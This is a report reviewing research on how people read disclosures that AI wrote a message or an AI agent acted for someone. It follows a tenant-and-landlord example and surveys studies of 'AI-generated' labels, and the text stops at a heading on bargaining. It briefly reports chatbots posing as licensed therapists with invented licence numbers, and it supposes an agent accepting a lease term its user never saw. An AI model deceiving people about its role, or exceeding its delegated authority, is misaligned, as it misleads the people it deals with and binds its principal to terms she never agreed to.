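# How people interpret disclosures that an AI agent was involved in an action

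## What is there to disclose when an AI agent takes part in an action?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as sending a message, booking a table or making a purchase. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes agents as systems that "plan, make decisions, and execute tasks without constant human input". Most agents run on the same language models as chatbots. A chatbot returns text to the person typing, whereas an agent also has tools, such as an email account, a calendar or a payment card. The user sets a goal, and the model makes a plan and uses a tool to take the first step, then reads the result and adjusts the plan before the next step. Google's AI Mode has reserved restaurant tables for American users since November 2025, and ChatGPT became able to book tables through Yelp in August 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act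 for them*).

Each of these actions reaches someone, such as a restaurant that gets a booking, a seller who gets an offer or a landlord who gets an email. A disclosure is any statement, label, icon or spoken notice from which that person can learn that AI was involved. Without one, they may not know. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of someone who receives an email that an agent sent for its user. To decide what a disclosure should contain, we first need to work out what there is to know.

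### The parties

The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The recipient is the person who receives the agent's message or is affected by its action. The provider is the company that builds and runs the agent. Suppose a tenant, Ana, uses an assistant app to write to her landlord. Ana is the principal, the app is the agent, the landlord is the recipient, and the company behind the app is the provider.

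Principals can also be businesses. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), mentions agents that handle customer queries, process refunds and recommend products. A landlord can have an agent too, in which case the two agents write to each other, and each human is both the principal of one agent and the recipient of the other's messages.

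The provider is easy to forget because the message may not name it, but its interests can differ from Ana's. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI about handing 45 everyday tasks to agents. For each task, they asked how far the agent might serve the provider's business goals over the user's needs. A landlord negotiating with Ana's app has reason to wonder how far it serves the provider over Ana.

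Sometimes the message is also about a third person. The experiment in *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) put participants in the position of sender, recipient or subject of information that an assistant passes on. If Ana's agent mentions her flatmate's night shifts while arranging a repair visit, the flatmate is the subject, and a notice addressed to the landlord doesn't tell the flatmate that an agent was involved.

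### Content and action

A single "AI" label often has to cover two separate things: how a text, picture or recording was made, and who decided on and carried out a step in an action.

AI can take an action without writing the content, or write the content without taking the action. A property manager might write a rent reminder without AI and have an agent work out each month who is late and send it to them. Or Ana might ask a chatbot for a letter of complaint to her landlord, then read, print, sign and post it herself. If the letter were labelled "AI-generated", the landlord would correctly learn that AI wrote it, but not whether Ana stands behind the complaint.

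Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains one duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system and a separate duty, in Article 50(2), to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that both duties can apply when an agent acts on other people.

The answer to each question can also be more detailed than yes or no. For content, *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) separates four aspects of writing with AI: whether something else could have replaced the AI's contribution, how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately the writer steered the output, and how much of the AI's text went straight into the final version. When writers had steered the AI less deliberately, readers thought disclosure was more necessary, but writers thought it was less necessary.

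For actions, the important distinction is between doing a task and committing to its result. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents who were open to some automation how they would want the AI to perform each task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% described help or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI carrying out the task, and 25.6% described both. One respondent wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Here the agent would do nearly all the work, and the human would make the only binding decision. A recipient who knows only that "AI was used" can't tell whether the agent also made that decision.

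Most experiments with AI labels have been about content such as articles, images and social media posts. They apply to Ana's landlord only by analogy, because a person judging an article isn't making a deal with whoever sent it.

### What it means to understand a disclosure correctly

A recipient understands a disclosure correctly when, after reading it, the recipient's beliefs match the facts on five points:

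1. whether a human or a machine is on the other end;
2. whom it acts for;
3. who chose the wording or the terms;
4. whether a human approved this step;
5. who answers for it.

The first is the most familiar, and much of the debate about chatbots doesn't go beyond it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that a conversational AI system should answer explicitly, without evasion, whenever someone asks "Are you a human?" or "Are you an AI assistant?" That helps people who think to ask, but a landlord reading an ordinary email about a boiler has no particular reason to ask.

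Knowing that a machine is on the other end doesn't tell someone whom it works for. It might work for Ana, for a relocation firm her employer hired, or in practice for an app that earns commission on new leases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of ways in which agents fail people, treats this as uncertainty about the capacity in which an agent acts and the authority its actions seem to carry. One of its examples is a set of bots on Meta's AI Studio that posed as licensed therapists and gave invented licence numbers. Someone could know that they were talking to a bot and still be badly wrong about its role.

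The third point, who chose the words or terms, matters because people draw conclusions about a person from both. A landlord may take a curt email as a sign that Ana is angry. If the email includes a rent figure, the landlord will take it as a sign of what she can afford, but that inference is sound only if she picked the figure.

Approval, the fourth point, means a human's decision to let a particular action go ahead, whether or not that person read it closely. The definition is deliberately broad because people often approve actions with little review. Wheeler and colleagues open with an imagined user, Maya, whose agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a recipe. She approves all four with one tap. A landlord who hears that Maya approved the reply will probably assume she read it.

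The last thing to disclose is who has to put things right if the message is false or the deal goes wrong. For businesses in Britain, this is fairly clear. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), a law firm's note on the regulator's guidance, explains that consumer protection law applies to the conduct of a company's AI agents as it does to human conduct. So a customer who sees "you are chatting with an AI" and concludes that nobody will be held to the refund the AI promised has misunderstood, even though the notice is true.

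Correct understanding in this sense concerns beliefs, not attitudes. A landlord may have all five facts right and still dislike the arrangement intensely. The standard is also demanding, and few recipients need to meet all of it every time. When a plumber is due to visit, the landlord may care only that the time is firm. A landlord who is unsure also falls short of the standard but can write back and ask, whereas one who is confidently mistaken won't.

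### Ana and her landlord: five cases

Ana's lease is coming up for renewal and her heating doesn't work. She could involve AI in her correspondence in at least five ways:

1. Ana writes the email herself and an AI tool corrects the spelling.
2. Ana gives an AI tool a one-line request, it drafts the email, and she reads the draft and sends it.
3. Her agent drafts a reply to the landlord's latest email, her phone shows a prompt, and she taps "approve" without reading.
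4. Months ago Ana told her agent to deal with routine messages from the landlord. It now replies about the heating and sends the email without asking her.
5. The agent negotiates the renewal over several messages and accepts a term Ana never saw, which makes her pay for small repairs.

The five facts look like this:

| Case | Human or machine on the other end? | Acts for | Who chose the wording or terms? | Did a human approve this step? | Who answers for it? |
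|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI corrects spelling | Human | Ana, for herself | Ana | Yes, she wrote it | Ana |
| 2. AI drafts, Ana reads and sends | Human | Ana, for herself | AI, and Ana agreed to it | Yes, after reading | Ana |
| 3. Ana taps "approve" unread | Machine, apart from the tap | Ana | AI | Yes, without reading | Ana |
| 4. Standing instruction | Machine | Ana | AI | No | Ana |
| 5. Agent negotiates and accepts | Machine | Ana | AI, including the terms | No | Ana, though she may dispute it |

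Some of these entries are debatable. Case 3, the unread tap, could go under "human", since no email goes out until Ana acts. "Machine" seems the better answer because the agent processes the landlord's email and writes the reply. If the landlord writes "I'm sorry, I know it's been a hard winter for you", Ana may never read it. The last column is based on the assumption that someone who sets an agent to work is responsible for what it does in her name. In case 5, Ana could object that she never gave the agent authority over repairs, and she might try to shift the loss to the provider.

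The landlord could receive the same email, word for word, in cases 2, 3 and 4. The text wouldn't show whether Ana had read it, and neither would several plausible notices. "Drafted by AI and approved by Ana" is true whether she read the draft or tapped without looking. The difference matters to the landlord, because Ana knows what she has promised only if she read the draft. She knows as little about the message in case 3, where she taps without reading, as in case 4, where she gives a standing instruction. Yet case 3 counts as a yes on the fourth point and case 4 as a no, which is a problem for any notice designed around human approval.

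"AI-assisted" is similarly ambiguous at the other end of the range. It describes the spelling correction and the full draft equally well, and a generous reader could apply it even to the case where someone taps without reading. Schemes that grade AI involvement in tiers have to draw a line somewhere among these cases, and recipients have to guess where.

The column showing whom the agent acts for is the same in every case. Ana always knows who that is, but the landlord may not when a polite message about radiators arrives from an unfamiliar address.

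### How many people let agents act for them

Estimates of use differ by a factor of more than ten, mostly because the surveys define "agent" differently. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, in which 68% of 2,026 American adults said they used an AI agent at least once a week. Channel V Media, a public relations firm that sells advice on visibility in AI answers, put current use at 8% of 7,675 adults in June 2026, according to Rijo. The polling company Ipsos (2026), working with the research group Epoch AI, surveyed a panel of 2,021 adults in March. About half had used any AI service in the past week, and 9% of those had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously, or roughly one adult in twenty. SEON's figure is hard to reconcile with this, since it implies that more people use agents every week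 than used any AI in a week in March. Many of its respondents were presumably thinking of chatbots. The Ipsos figure deserves the most weight because the panel is recruited by random sampling of addresses and the question described what the system did, but it is also the oldest of the three and has probably risen since. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in February what kind of AI came to mind first, fewer than 1% named agents. Someone who labels a message "sent by an AI agent" therefore can't assume that recipients share a meaning for the term.

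More people are willing to use AI agents than actually use them, and willingness drops sharply when people have no chance to check. In the Channel V Media survey, 40% would hand over at least one everyday task, but no more than 12% chose any single task, and only 5% would let an agent buy a car. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) describes a poll of 1,442 Australian adults in October in which half would not allow any of ten common activities without checking first. The activity most often allowed was adding items to a shopping list, at 25%.

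People's willingness to use AI varies across Ana's cases. AI help with writing, as in cases 1 and 2, is already common: 59% of the past-week AI users in the Ipsos survey had used it to write or edit text. Wheeler and colleagues found that respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 25.3% of communication scenarios, the highest share in any of nine areas of life. The general public would likely be more cautious, since 88% of their sample rated themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI. Some people would also let AI negotiate, as in case 5. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, 28% of Americans would definitely or probably let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, though 55% definitely would not let it represent them in a legal dispute. All of these surveys covered people's own use of AI, as in Ana's position, and none covered how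 people in the landlord's position respond to it.

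## What do people take "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" to mean?

A landlord who sees "AI-generated" at the bottom of Ana's email has to work out from that label how much of the email is hers. Some researchers study such labels by asking people what they mean. Others label a headline or picture and measure whether people are less likely to believe or share it. A drop in belief shows that readers concluded something from the label, but not what they concluded. Only the first kind of study measures comprehension, and there are far fewer of them.

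Nearly all of these experiments concern labelled content, and none of the participants received a message that an agent had sent on someone's behalf. Much of the evidence on how people understand the labels dates from 2023 and early 2024, when fewer people had used the tools that the labels describe.

### Matching words to content

In a 2023 working paper, Ziv Epstein, Cathy Fang, Antonio Arechar and David Rand tested which terms people apply to different types of content. They surveyed more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. According to Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?*, each participant received one of nine terms at random: "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool", "AI manipulated", "artificial", "synthetic", "deepfake", "manipulated", "not real" or "edited". Participants then read descriptions of 20 types of content and judged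 whether their term applied to each.

The descriptions differed in whether AI had made the content and whether the content could mislead. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief that draws on the same survey, gives examples. A video of events that never happened, built from scratch by an algorithm, is both AI-made and misleading. A family photo from which an algorithm has removed strangers is AI-made and harmless. Real footage that someone has spliced to change its context is misleading but involves no AI.

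People applied "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most consistently to AI-made content, whether or not it was misleading. They applied "deepfake" and "manipulated" most consistently to misleading content, however it was made. "Edited", "synthetic" and "not real" had no close link with either. Adding "AI" to "manipulated" was enough to shift people's attention from whether content was misleading to whether AI had made it. Age, education and familiarity with AI made little difference to the answers, but language did. Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, whereas the word suggests automation in English, Spanish and Portuguese.

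The survey somewhat supports separating process labels, which state how something was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may mislead. If a platform wants to tell people that AI made a picture, "AI-generated" is better than "synthetic".

However, participants in this survey knew the facts and judged whether a label fitted them, whereas people who read a disclosure see only the label and must guess the facts. Someone can agree that "AI generated" fits a family photo with the strangers removed, but still imagine a picture made entirely by AI when they see the label alone.

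### What a bare "AI-generated" suggests

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, used two online experiments with 4,976 people to study what people infer from the label. The first ran in August and September 2023 with American participants. Each participant saw 16 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, half of them true, and rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. Each story had an original headline and one written by ChatGPT, and each participant saw only one of the two.

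Participants rated unlabeled ChatGPT headlines as slightly more accurate than unlabeled human ones. Adding the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of the ChatGPT headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale and ratings of the human headlines by 0.12 to 0.20 points. The label alone must have caused the drop, since ratings fell regardless of who had written the headlines.

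That left the reason open. Readers might distrust anything AI has touched, or they might distrust only what they imagine AI has written without help. To find out, Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment in March 2024 with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. It worked as follows:

1. They divided participants at random into five groups. A control group would see no labels, and the other four would see a label on every AI-written headline.
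2. They gave three of the labelled groups a definition of "AI-generated", which differed from group to group. The fourth got no definition.
3. They asked the groups with a definition what it said, then showed it to them again.
4. Everyone rated the same ten stories for accuracy and willingness to share.

| Group | What the researchers said "AI-generated" meant | Change in ratings compared with no label |
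|---|---|---|
| No definition | Nothing | −0.10 points |
| Weak definition | A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article; AI improved the clarity and style | No significant change |
| Medium definition | A journalist chose the topic; AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | No significant change |
| Strong definition | AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 points |

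Participants who were given no definition had to rely on their own idea of the label. They rated the labelled headlines 0.14 points lower than the weak group, which was told that AI had polished the style, and 0.11 points lower than the medium group. Their ratings were within 0.02 points of those of the strong group, which was told that AI had done everything. They therefore reacted as if AI had done everything, not just polished the style. A general dislike of AI can't explain this pattern, because the weak and medium groups also knew that AI had been involved and didn't mark the headlines down.

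The inference is good but not certain. The effects are very small, around a tenth of a point out of six. The difference between "no definition" and "strong definition" was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from 0.10 points in one direction to 0.06 in the other, so a real difference as large as the label's whole effect is still possible. Among Americans alone, only the group given the weak definition had ratings that differed significantly from those of the group given no definition. The weak and medium definitions may also have reassured participants. Both mention a journalist, which may have led participants to trust the headlines more, whatever they had assumed before.

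After the ratings, Altay and Gilardi also asked participants how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with possible meanings of "AI-generated" on a headline outside the study. Those who had received no definition agreed most that AI wrote the whole article (an average of 5.11). They also tended to agree that the label covers smaller jobs, such as summarising an article into a headline or writing a first draft. They tended to disagree that AI had chosen the topic (3.29) or checked the facts (3.63).

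Altay and Gilardi conclude that people expect headlines labelled in this way to have come from AI "with no human supervision", but their data best support a narrower claim, that people think AI wrote all the words. None of the definitions mentioned whether an editor had read the article before publication, and on average participants didn't think that AI had picked the subject. For Ana's landlord, "AI-generated" therefore probably suggests that none of the wording is hers. Altay and Gilardi didn't ask whether the label also suggests that she never read the email.

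Open-ended answers from another experiment support this. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, Rae (2024) showed 1,641 people short human-written texts, which were either jokes or passages about news, travel or mental health. Rae randomly credited each text to a named person, to a named person "with AI assistance", or as "AI-generated". At the end, participants explained what the two AI credits meant for how the content was created. For "AI-generated", 592 said that no human had been involved, and only 154 described a human role.

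Even here, "no human involved" refers to the writing and not necessarily to the approval. Rae classed this answer as no human intervention: "That AI likely wrote the whole thing and John Doe just published it." The respondent still believed that a person had decided to publish the text, much as Ana does when she taps "approve".

People want the "AI-generated" label used even when AI did less than they take the label to mean. In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, participants agreed most strongly that headlines should carry the label when AI wrote the whole article (5.77 out of seven), but they also favoured it for most smaller uses (5.09 on average). A publisher who followed those wishes would put "AI-generated" on an article that AI had only tidied, and readers would overestimate what AI had done.

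In 2024, Meta began putting "Made with AI" on photos, including some with only minor edits, such as a background extended with a generative tool. According to Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels*, users objected that the label punished trivial changes, and Meta revised it. The label was literally true of those photos, so the complaint makes sense only if viewers would take it to mean that AI had done much more than make a minor edit.

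### "With AI assistance" has no settled meaning

Whereas "AI-generated" has a dominant reading, Rae's respondents disagreed widely about "By John Doe with AI assistance". Their answers, which Rae sorted by the point at which the human and the AI hand work to each other, came out as follows:

| What "with AI assistance" means | Respondents | Who wrote the text? |
|---|---|---|
| The human has the idea or outline, and AI writes | 144 | AI |
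| AI does everything | 115 | AI |
| The human writes a draft, and AI corrects it | 111 | Human |
| AI finds or checks the facts, and the human writes | 74 | Human |
| AI writes a draft, and the human edits it | 39 | AI, then human |
| The human finds or checks the facts, and AI writes | 37 | AI |
| The human starts writing, and AI finishes | 19 | Both |
| AI has the idea, and the human writes | 15 | Human |
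| AI starts writing, and the human finishes | 2 | Both |

If each respondent was counted only once, 296 people thought that AI had done the writing, 200 thought that the human had, and 60 were in between. So readers can't tell from "AI-assisted" who chose the wording. The 111 people who thought of grammar and spelling had in mind something like Ana's spell-checked email, and the 144 who thought of a human giving instructions to a chatbot had in mind something like the email AI drafts for her. The 115 who thought AI had done everything would see no difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated".

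Respondents who mentioned accuracy tended to think that AI assistance made content less accurate (about three quarters of 57 comments) but that "AI-generated" content was more accurate (80% of 40 comments). Some reasoned that computers are good at facts and don't lie. These are small numbers, but they suggest that a label meant to be milder can leave a worse impression. In the ratings, the two AI credits made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found the content. Participants were a little less satisfied with both than with a human byline, and the two AI credits didn't differ significantly from each other.

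Respondents in Rae's May 2024 paper often explained AI assistance by comparing it to autocorrect and spellcheck. People probably make different comparisons now that AI help with writing has become common. Someone who regularly asks a chatbot to tidy an email may have a more definite, and perhaps more forgiving, idea of AI assistance than Rae's respondents did.

The most recent evidence on graded words is an October 2025 experiment in which 415 American adults rated a short story about a fashion trend. The story came from either Reuters or a company blog and was labeled "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". On a seven-point scale of believability, accuracy and authenticity, it scored 5.03 when "AI-influenced", 4.41 when "AI-assisted" and 3.85 when "AI-generated". That is a much bigger spread than Rae found, and the participants treated the words as steps on a scale.

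But a footnote under each story explained the terms, so participants didn't have to guess what "assisted" meant, as a landlord would. The scores also measure how credible participants found the story, not what they thought AI had done to it. "AI-influenced" may have scored best because people understood that a human had stayed in control, or only because "influenced" sounds less drastic. The "AI-generated" story came last even though the footnote stated that a human had edited it. Even with the explanation, 53 of the 500 people recruited couldn't correctly recall which label they had seen. The later discussion of current labelling schemes covers whether people can tell graded categories apart well enough for such a scheme.

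### Why a label about process lowers belief

In the five-country survey, participants said that both process labels and harm labels would make them less confident that the events shown had happened, even though process labels are supposed to be neutral about whether something is true.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans, run in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as both AI-made and misleading. Some saw a label below the picture and others saw no label. Participants first said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post. They then did an unrelated task, so that the label would no longer be fresh in their minds, and rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

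The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's ratings vary. In October, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. These shifts are small. A drop of 0.14 would put the average person who saw the label at about the 44th percentile of those who didn't, and a drop of 0.27 at about the 39th. The difference between "AI-generated" and "manipulated" was statistically significant, but the one between "AI-generated" and "false" was not.

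In December the researchers built labels from separate statements. A label could describe the picture as "generated using artificial intelligence" or as "edited or digitally altered", and it could add a warning that the picture "could mislead people". On average, the AI statement lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations, the editing statement by 0.12 and the warning by 0.14. A label with both the AI statement and the warning lowered belief by 0.34 compared with no label, about the sum of their separate effects. The plain "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on sharing in either experiment.

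Participants also rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than "false" or "misleading" for understanding how the picture was made. In October they rated it less helpful than the other labels for judging whether the content was true. In December they rated it more helpful than "misleading" even for that, although the label contains no information about truth.

This inference is often sensible for pictures. A photo of an event is normally evidence that the event happened, but not once we learn that a machine drew it. By contrast, a written claim, such as the one in Ana's email that her radiators have been cold since Tuesday, is equally true or false whoever wrote it. The landlord may still have a reason for doubt, since a language model can invent details that Ana never checked, but he or she can't know from "AI-generated" alone whether that has happened.

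Every picture in these experiments was misleading, so believing a post less because of its label was always the right response. Testing whether people use the label well also requires AI-made pictures paired with true claims. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, included such posts in a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union in April 2025. Participants judged 24 posts, six for each combination of AI-made or human-made picture and true or false claim. One post paired an AI-made picture with the true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI-made picture, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

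People who saw labels correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI-made pictures, compared with 82.1% for people who saw no labels. They were also more likely to reject true claims with AI-made pictures, and overall they were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that participants treated the label as a sign that the claim was false.

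The researchers had correctly told both labelled groups that the platform marks images that might come from AI, but participants still treated the label as a judgment on whether the claim was true. The task may have encouraged this, because it asked them to identify posts with false claims, and people looking for falsehoods will use whatever clue they have. Still, the result suggests that an accurate definition can't always prevent this misreading. Altay and Gilardi's weak definition removed the drop in belief by telling people that AI had done very little, which would be dishonest if AI had made the whole picture.

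The newest large study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), also found a drop in belief. It showed 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy, and those who saw an AI label rated the article as less accurate. Participants were a nationally representative probability sample, so they were randomly invited, whereas Altay and Gilardi, Rae, and Wittenberg and colleagues all used online panels that people sign up for. The effect on belief is therefore not limited to the kind of person who joins survey panels. The study shows how labels change judgements of accuracy, not what people think the labels mean, so the evidence that people take them to mean full automation still rests mainly on answers from 2024 or earlier.

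*Human or AI*, a report from the Canadian policy institute The Dais, found that small AI labels made no meaningful difference to trust or sharing in a Canadian survey that used an imitation of Facebook. Only a label that covered the whole screen until the user removed it had a significant effect. One reason may be that people overlook small labels. When Rae asked participants what had differed between the three texts they read, only a third identified the creator as a difference. Most experiments make labels easier to notice than they are in a crowded feed or inbox.

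### Whether a longer label would help

If a short label misleads people about how much AI did, a more detailed one might help. For *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues showed 105 American university students AI-made pictures with labels of three lengths in November and December 2024. The shortest label only identified the picture as AI-generated. The middle one added a description of the picture and the name of the AI model, and the longest also included a warning that the picture might not represent real events accurately.

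Students rated the longest label the clearest and most informative. On a five-point scale, it scored about 0.7 points higher than the shortest for clarity and 1.1 points higher for informativeness. Label length did not significantly affect how believable or manipulated the pictures seemed, or whether students would like or share them.

These ratings measure whether people feel informed. The experiment didn't test whether students who saw the longest label understood more accurately how the picture was made. They couldn't have learned from the extra words how much a person had contributed, because those words covered only the model and the picture's relation to reality. Asked what they wanted from labels, 24% of the students wanted to know whether AI had made the image fully or only partly, while 40% wanted technical details such as the tool. Ana's landlord couldn't tell from the model's name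 whether she had read her email.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU between December 2024 and February 2025. The discussions show why it is hard to put the degree of AI involvement into words. Participants found it difficult to decide whether and how to label a picture that AI had only edited. A few thought that small changes such as filters needed no label, since people had used filters for years without one. Others wanted a label on every AI edit because even a subtle change can alter what a picture means. Some suggested separate wording, such as "enhanced with AI" or "edited with AI", but one participant worried that this would make the system too complicated.

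In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, short definitions changed what participants took "AI-generated" to mean. Participants who had read the weak definition were more likely than others to say afterwards that the term meant improving a text, and those who had read the strong one were more likely to say that it meant writing the whole article. People can therefore learn a meaning quickly, but these participants had read the definition twice and answered a question about it within the same few minutes. A landlord opening an email would get no definition, and the next sender might use the same word differently.

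Only one of these experiments labelled something that replies to people, as an AI agent might, rather than a headline or a picture. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 students at a high school in Henan, China, in June 2025. The students saw replies that an AI bot had written to other people's posts, and news posts with AI-made pictures. One group saw no labels and another saw simple ones, such as "AI social bots" beside the bot's username. A third group could also hover over the bot's label to read that a large language model powered its automated responses. The simple label increased students' trust in the bots, but on news pictures it reduced their trust in the news. The detailed version slightly reduced trust in the bots' replies and strongly reduced the sharing of news. With about 20 students in each group, the differences could easily be chance. If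 they hold up in larger samples, researchers can't assume that a label which makes people doubt a headline will also make them doubt an account that answers them.

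## What do people conclude about the sender when AI is disclosed?

If Ana's landlord takes "AI-generated" to mean that none of the wording is hers, the landlord still has to decide whether she is busy, lazy, insincere or just sensible. That judgment could affect whether the landlord believes her about the heating and what rent they offer. A disclosure penalty is a drop in how people judge a sender or a message once they learn that AI was involved. Most research on it concerns written content, but a smaller group of experiments, in which AI shares information, bargains or causes harm, is closer to Ana's situation.

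### More AI, a lower opinion of the writer

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, measured how the penalty changes with AI's share of a text and with the text's purpose. Their study concerns content, though some of the texts were personal messages. They recruited 264 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform, of whom 261 stayed in the study, which worked as follows:

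1. Each participant read four of 18 texts, which included an apology letter, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel.
2. Participants rated the fictitious author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and how much they would like to deal with the author again.
3. The researchers told them that a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, "was generated or edited by AI", and highlighted the sentences in question.
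4. Participants rated the author again and explained any change.

AI had in fact written every text, with light human corrections, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random. The texts were the same, so any difference between 20% and 80% came from what readers believed.

As the stated percentage of AI involvement rose, ratings of the author fell on all five measures. Ratings of trust, caring and likability fell more for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter, than for descriptive texts, such as the encyclopedia entry, but ratings of competence fell less. Readers who rated their own AI skills more highly were more forgiving.

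Of the 929 usable explanations, 144 expressed doubt about the author's credibility or expertise, 103 mentioned a lack of effort, and 82 objected to AI in that kind of message. Readers who were told the message was at least 50% AI made 77 of the 103 comments about effort. But one reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter described as 10% AI, or about two sentences. In another 132 explanations, readers complained of mechanical or unnatural style, although the text was the same as in the first rating. The disclosure must have either drawn their attention to the style or led them to imagine a problem with it.

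The largest group of comments, 183, described the AI's role as appropriate, and about two thirds of these were about texts with an AI figure below 50%. The study's design may also exaggerate the penalty. Participants rated the same author twice and learned only the AI figure in between, so some may have felt that the researchers expected them to change their minds.

### Wanting disclosure and penalising it

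In Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins' *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, a study from Macquarie University in Sydney, 547 participants each read one message in favour of remote work. The message was either a work email or a social media post, and its sender was a person called JT. After reading it, participants learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had partly written it and used an AI tool to refine it, or that an AI tool had written it without any help or oversight from JT. They then rated JT's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale:

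| Who wrote the message | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with an AI tool | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| The AI tool alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

AI assistance made no significant difference to trust when the message was a work email, but it lowered trust when the message was a social media post, perhaps because people expect posts to be more personal. Messages written by AI alone lowered trust in both cases.

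Participants also said it was important to disclose the use of AI in writing, rating it 5.40 out of seven on average. People want disclosure but think less of senders who provide it, which Sahebi and colleagues call the disclosure paradox. This gives senders a reason not to disclose.

People can consistently want AI use disclosed and respond less favorably when it is. A reader may want to know about AI in order to take it into account, just as a house buyer wants to know about a leaking roof in order to offer less. Some participants gave roughly this reason, saying that disclosure lets readers judge or check a text for themselves.

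More surprisingly, participants didn't expect to react badly. When asked how they would view a text if they learned that its author had used AI to help, they gave an average rating of 4.17, where 4 meant neither more negatively nor more positively. Since the question was about help, this average fits the ratings of the AI-assisted work email but not those of the messages that AI wrote alone.

Some participants misidentified the message's author even right after reading a clear disclosure of who wrote it. The error rate was 22.3% in the AI-only group and 18.4% in the AI-assisted group, compared with 4.1% in the human-only group. The researchers excluded these participants from the main analysis, but the results held when they were included. Some participants may have counted JT as an author because JT sent the message, and it would be reasonable to think of Ana the same way.

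### When an agent passes on private information

JT's AI tool only wrote text, whereas the AI agent in *It's My Agent, Not Me* gathers private information, prepares a message and sends it automatically. The researchers ran the experiment in August 2025 with 169 American adults. They assigned each participant to one of six conditions, which varied whether the sender or the sender's agent shared the information and whether the participant was the sender, the recipient or the subject of the information.

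Each participant judged ten scenarios from a set of 60, all of which involved sharing something most people would consider private. In 20 the sender shared their own information, and in the other 40 someone else's. In one scenario, a person messages a friend about a mutual friend who has survived partner violence.

The researchers had an OpenAI model generate nine versions of each message, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. The mildest version in this scenario was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing one named Emily, the park where she jogs and the support meeting she attended, and mentioned her first therapy session. Participants answered yes or no to whether they would be comfortable with each version. Recipients in the agent condition, for example, judged whether they would be comfortable if the sender's AI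 assistant automatically shared the information with them in this way.

The agent condition resembles Ana's fourth case, in which her agent answers the landlord under a standing instruction, because no human approved the individual message. Participants learned about the agent from a line on the screen, which served as a disclosure.

Using an agent had no significant effect on acceptance overall. It mattered when the message identified someone, because acceptance then fell more steeply than it did when a human was the one sharing. A breakdown by role, which the researchers describe as exploratory, found these changes:

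| Role | Kind of message | Change in acceptance when an agent shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Fully identifies the sender, who is sharing their own information | 28 to 30 percentage points lower |
| Recipient | Fully identifies someone else | 13 to 15 points lower |
| Recipient | Gives details about someone else without identifying them | 14 to 16 points higher |
| Sender | Fully identifies the sender, without going into full detail | About 24 points lower |
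| Subject | Any | No significant change |

A landlord might be less comfortable reading the flatmate's name and night shifts in a message from Ana's agent than in one from Ana. The flatmate, whose details are being shared, might mind both messages equally.

Despite its title, the experiment measured comfort, and participants weren't asked who was at fault for revealing too much. A recipient who dislikes a message that opens "Jane here" but comes from Jane's AI assistant may think Jane careless, worry about what the assistant does with her information, or find it odd for software to write as Jane. Each reaction would produce the same "no" to a question about comfort. The scenarios were also imaginary, so no relationship was at stake. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a recipient's reaction to an agent depends on what the agent is sending, which a single average penalty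 for "AI involvement" would hide.

### Bargaining with someone's AI

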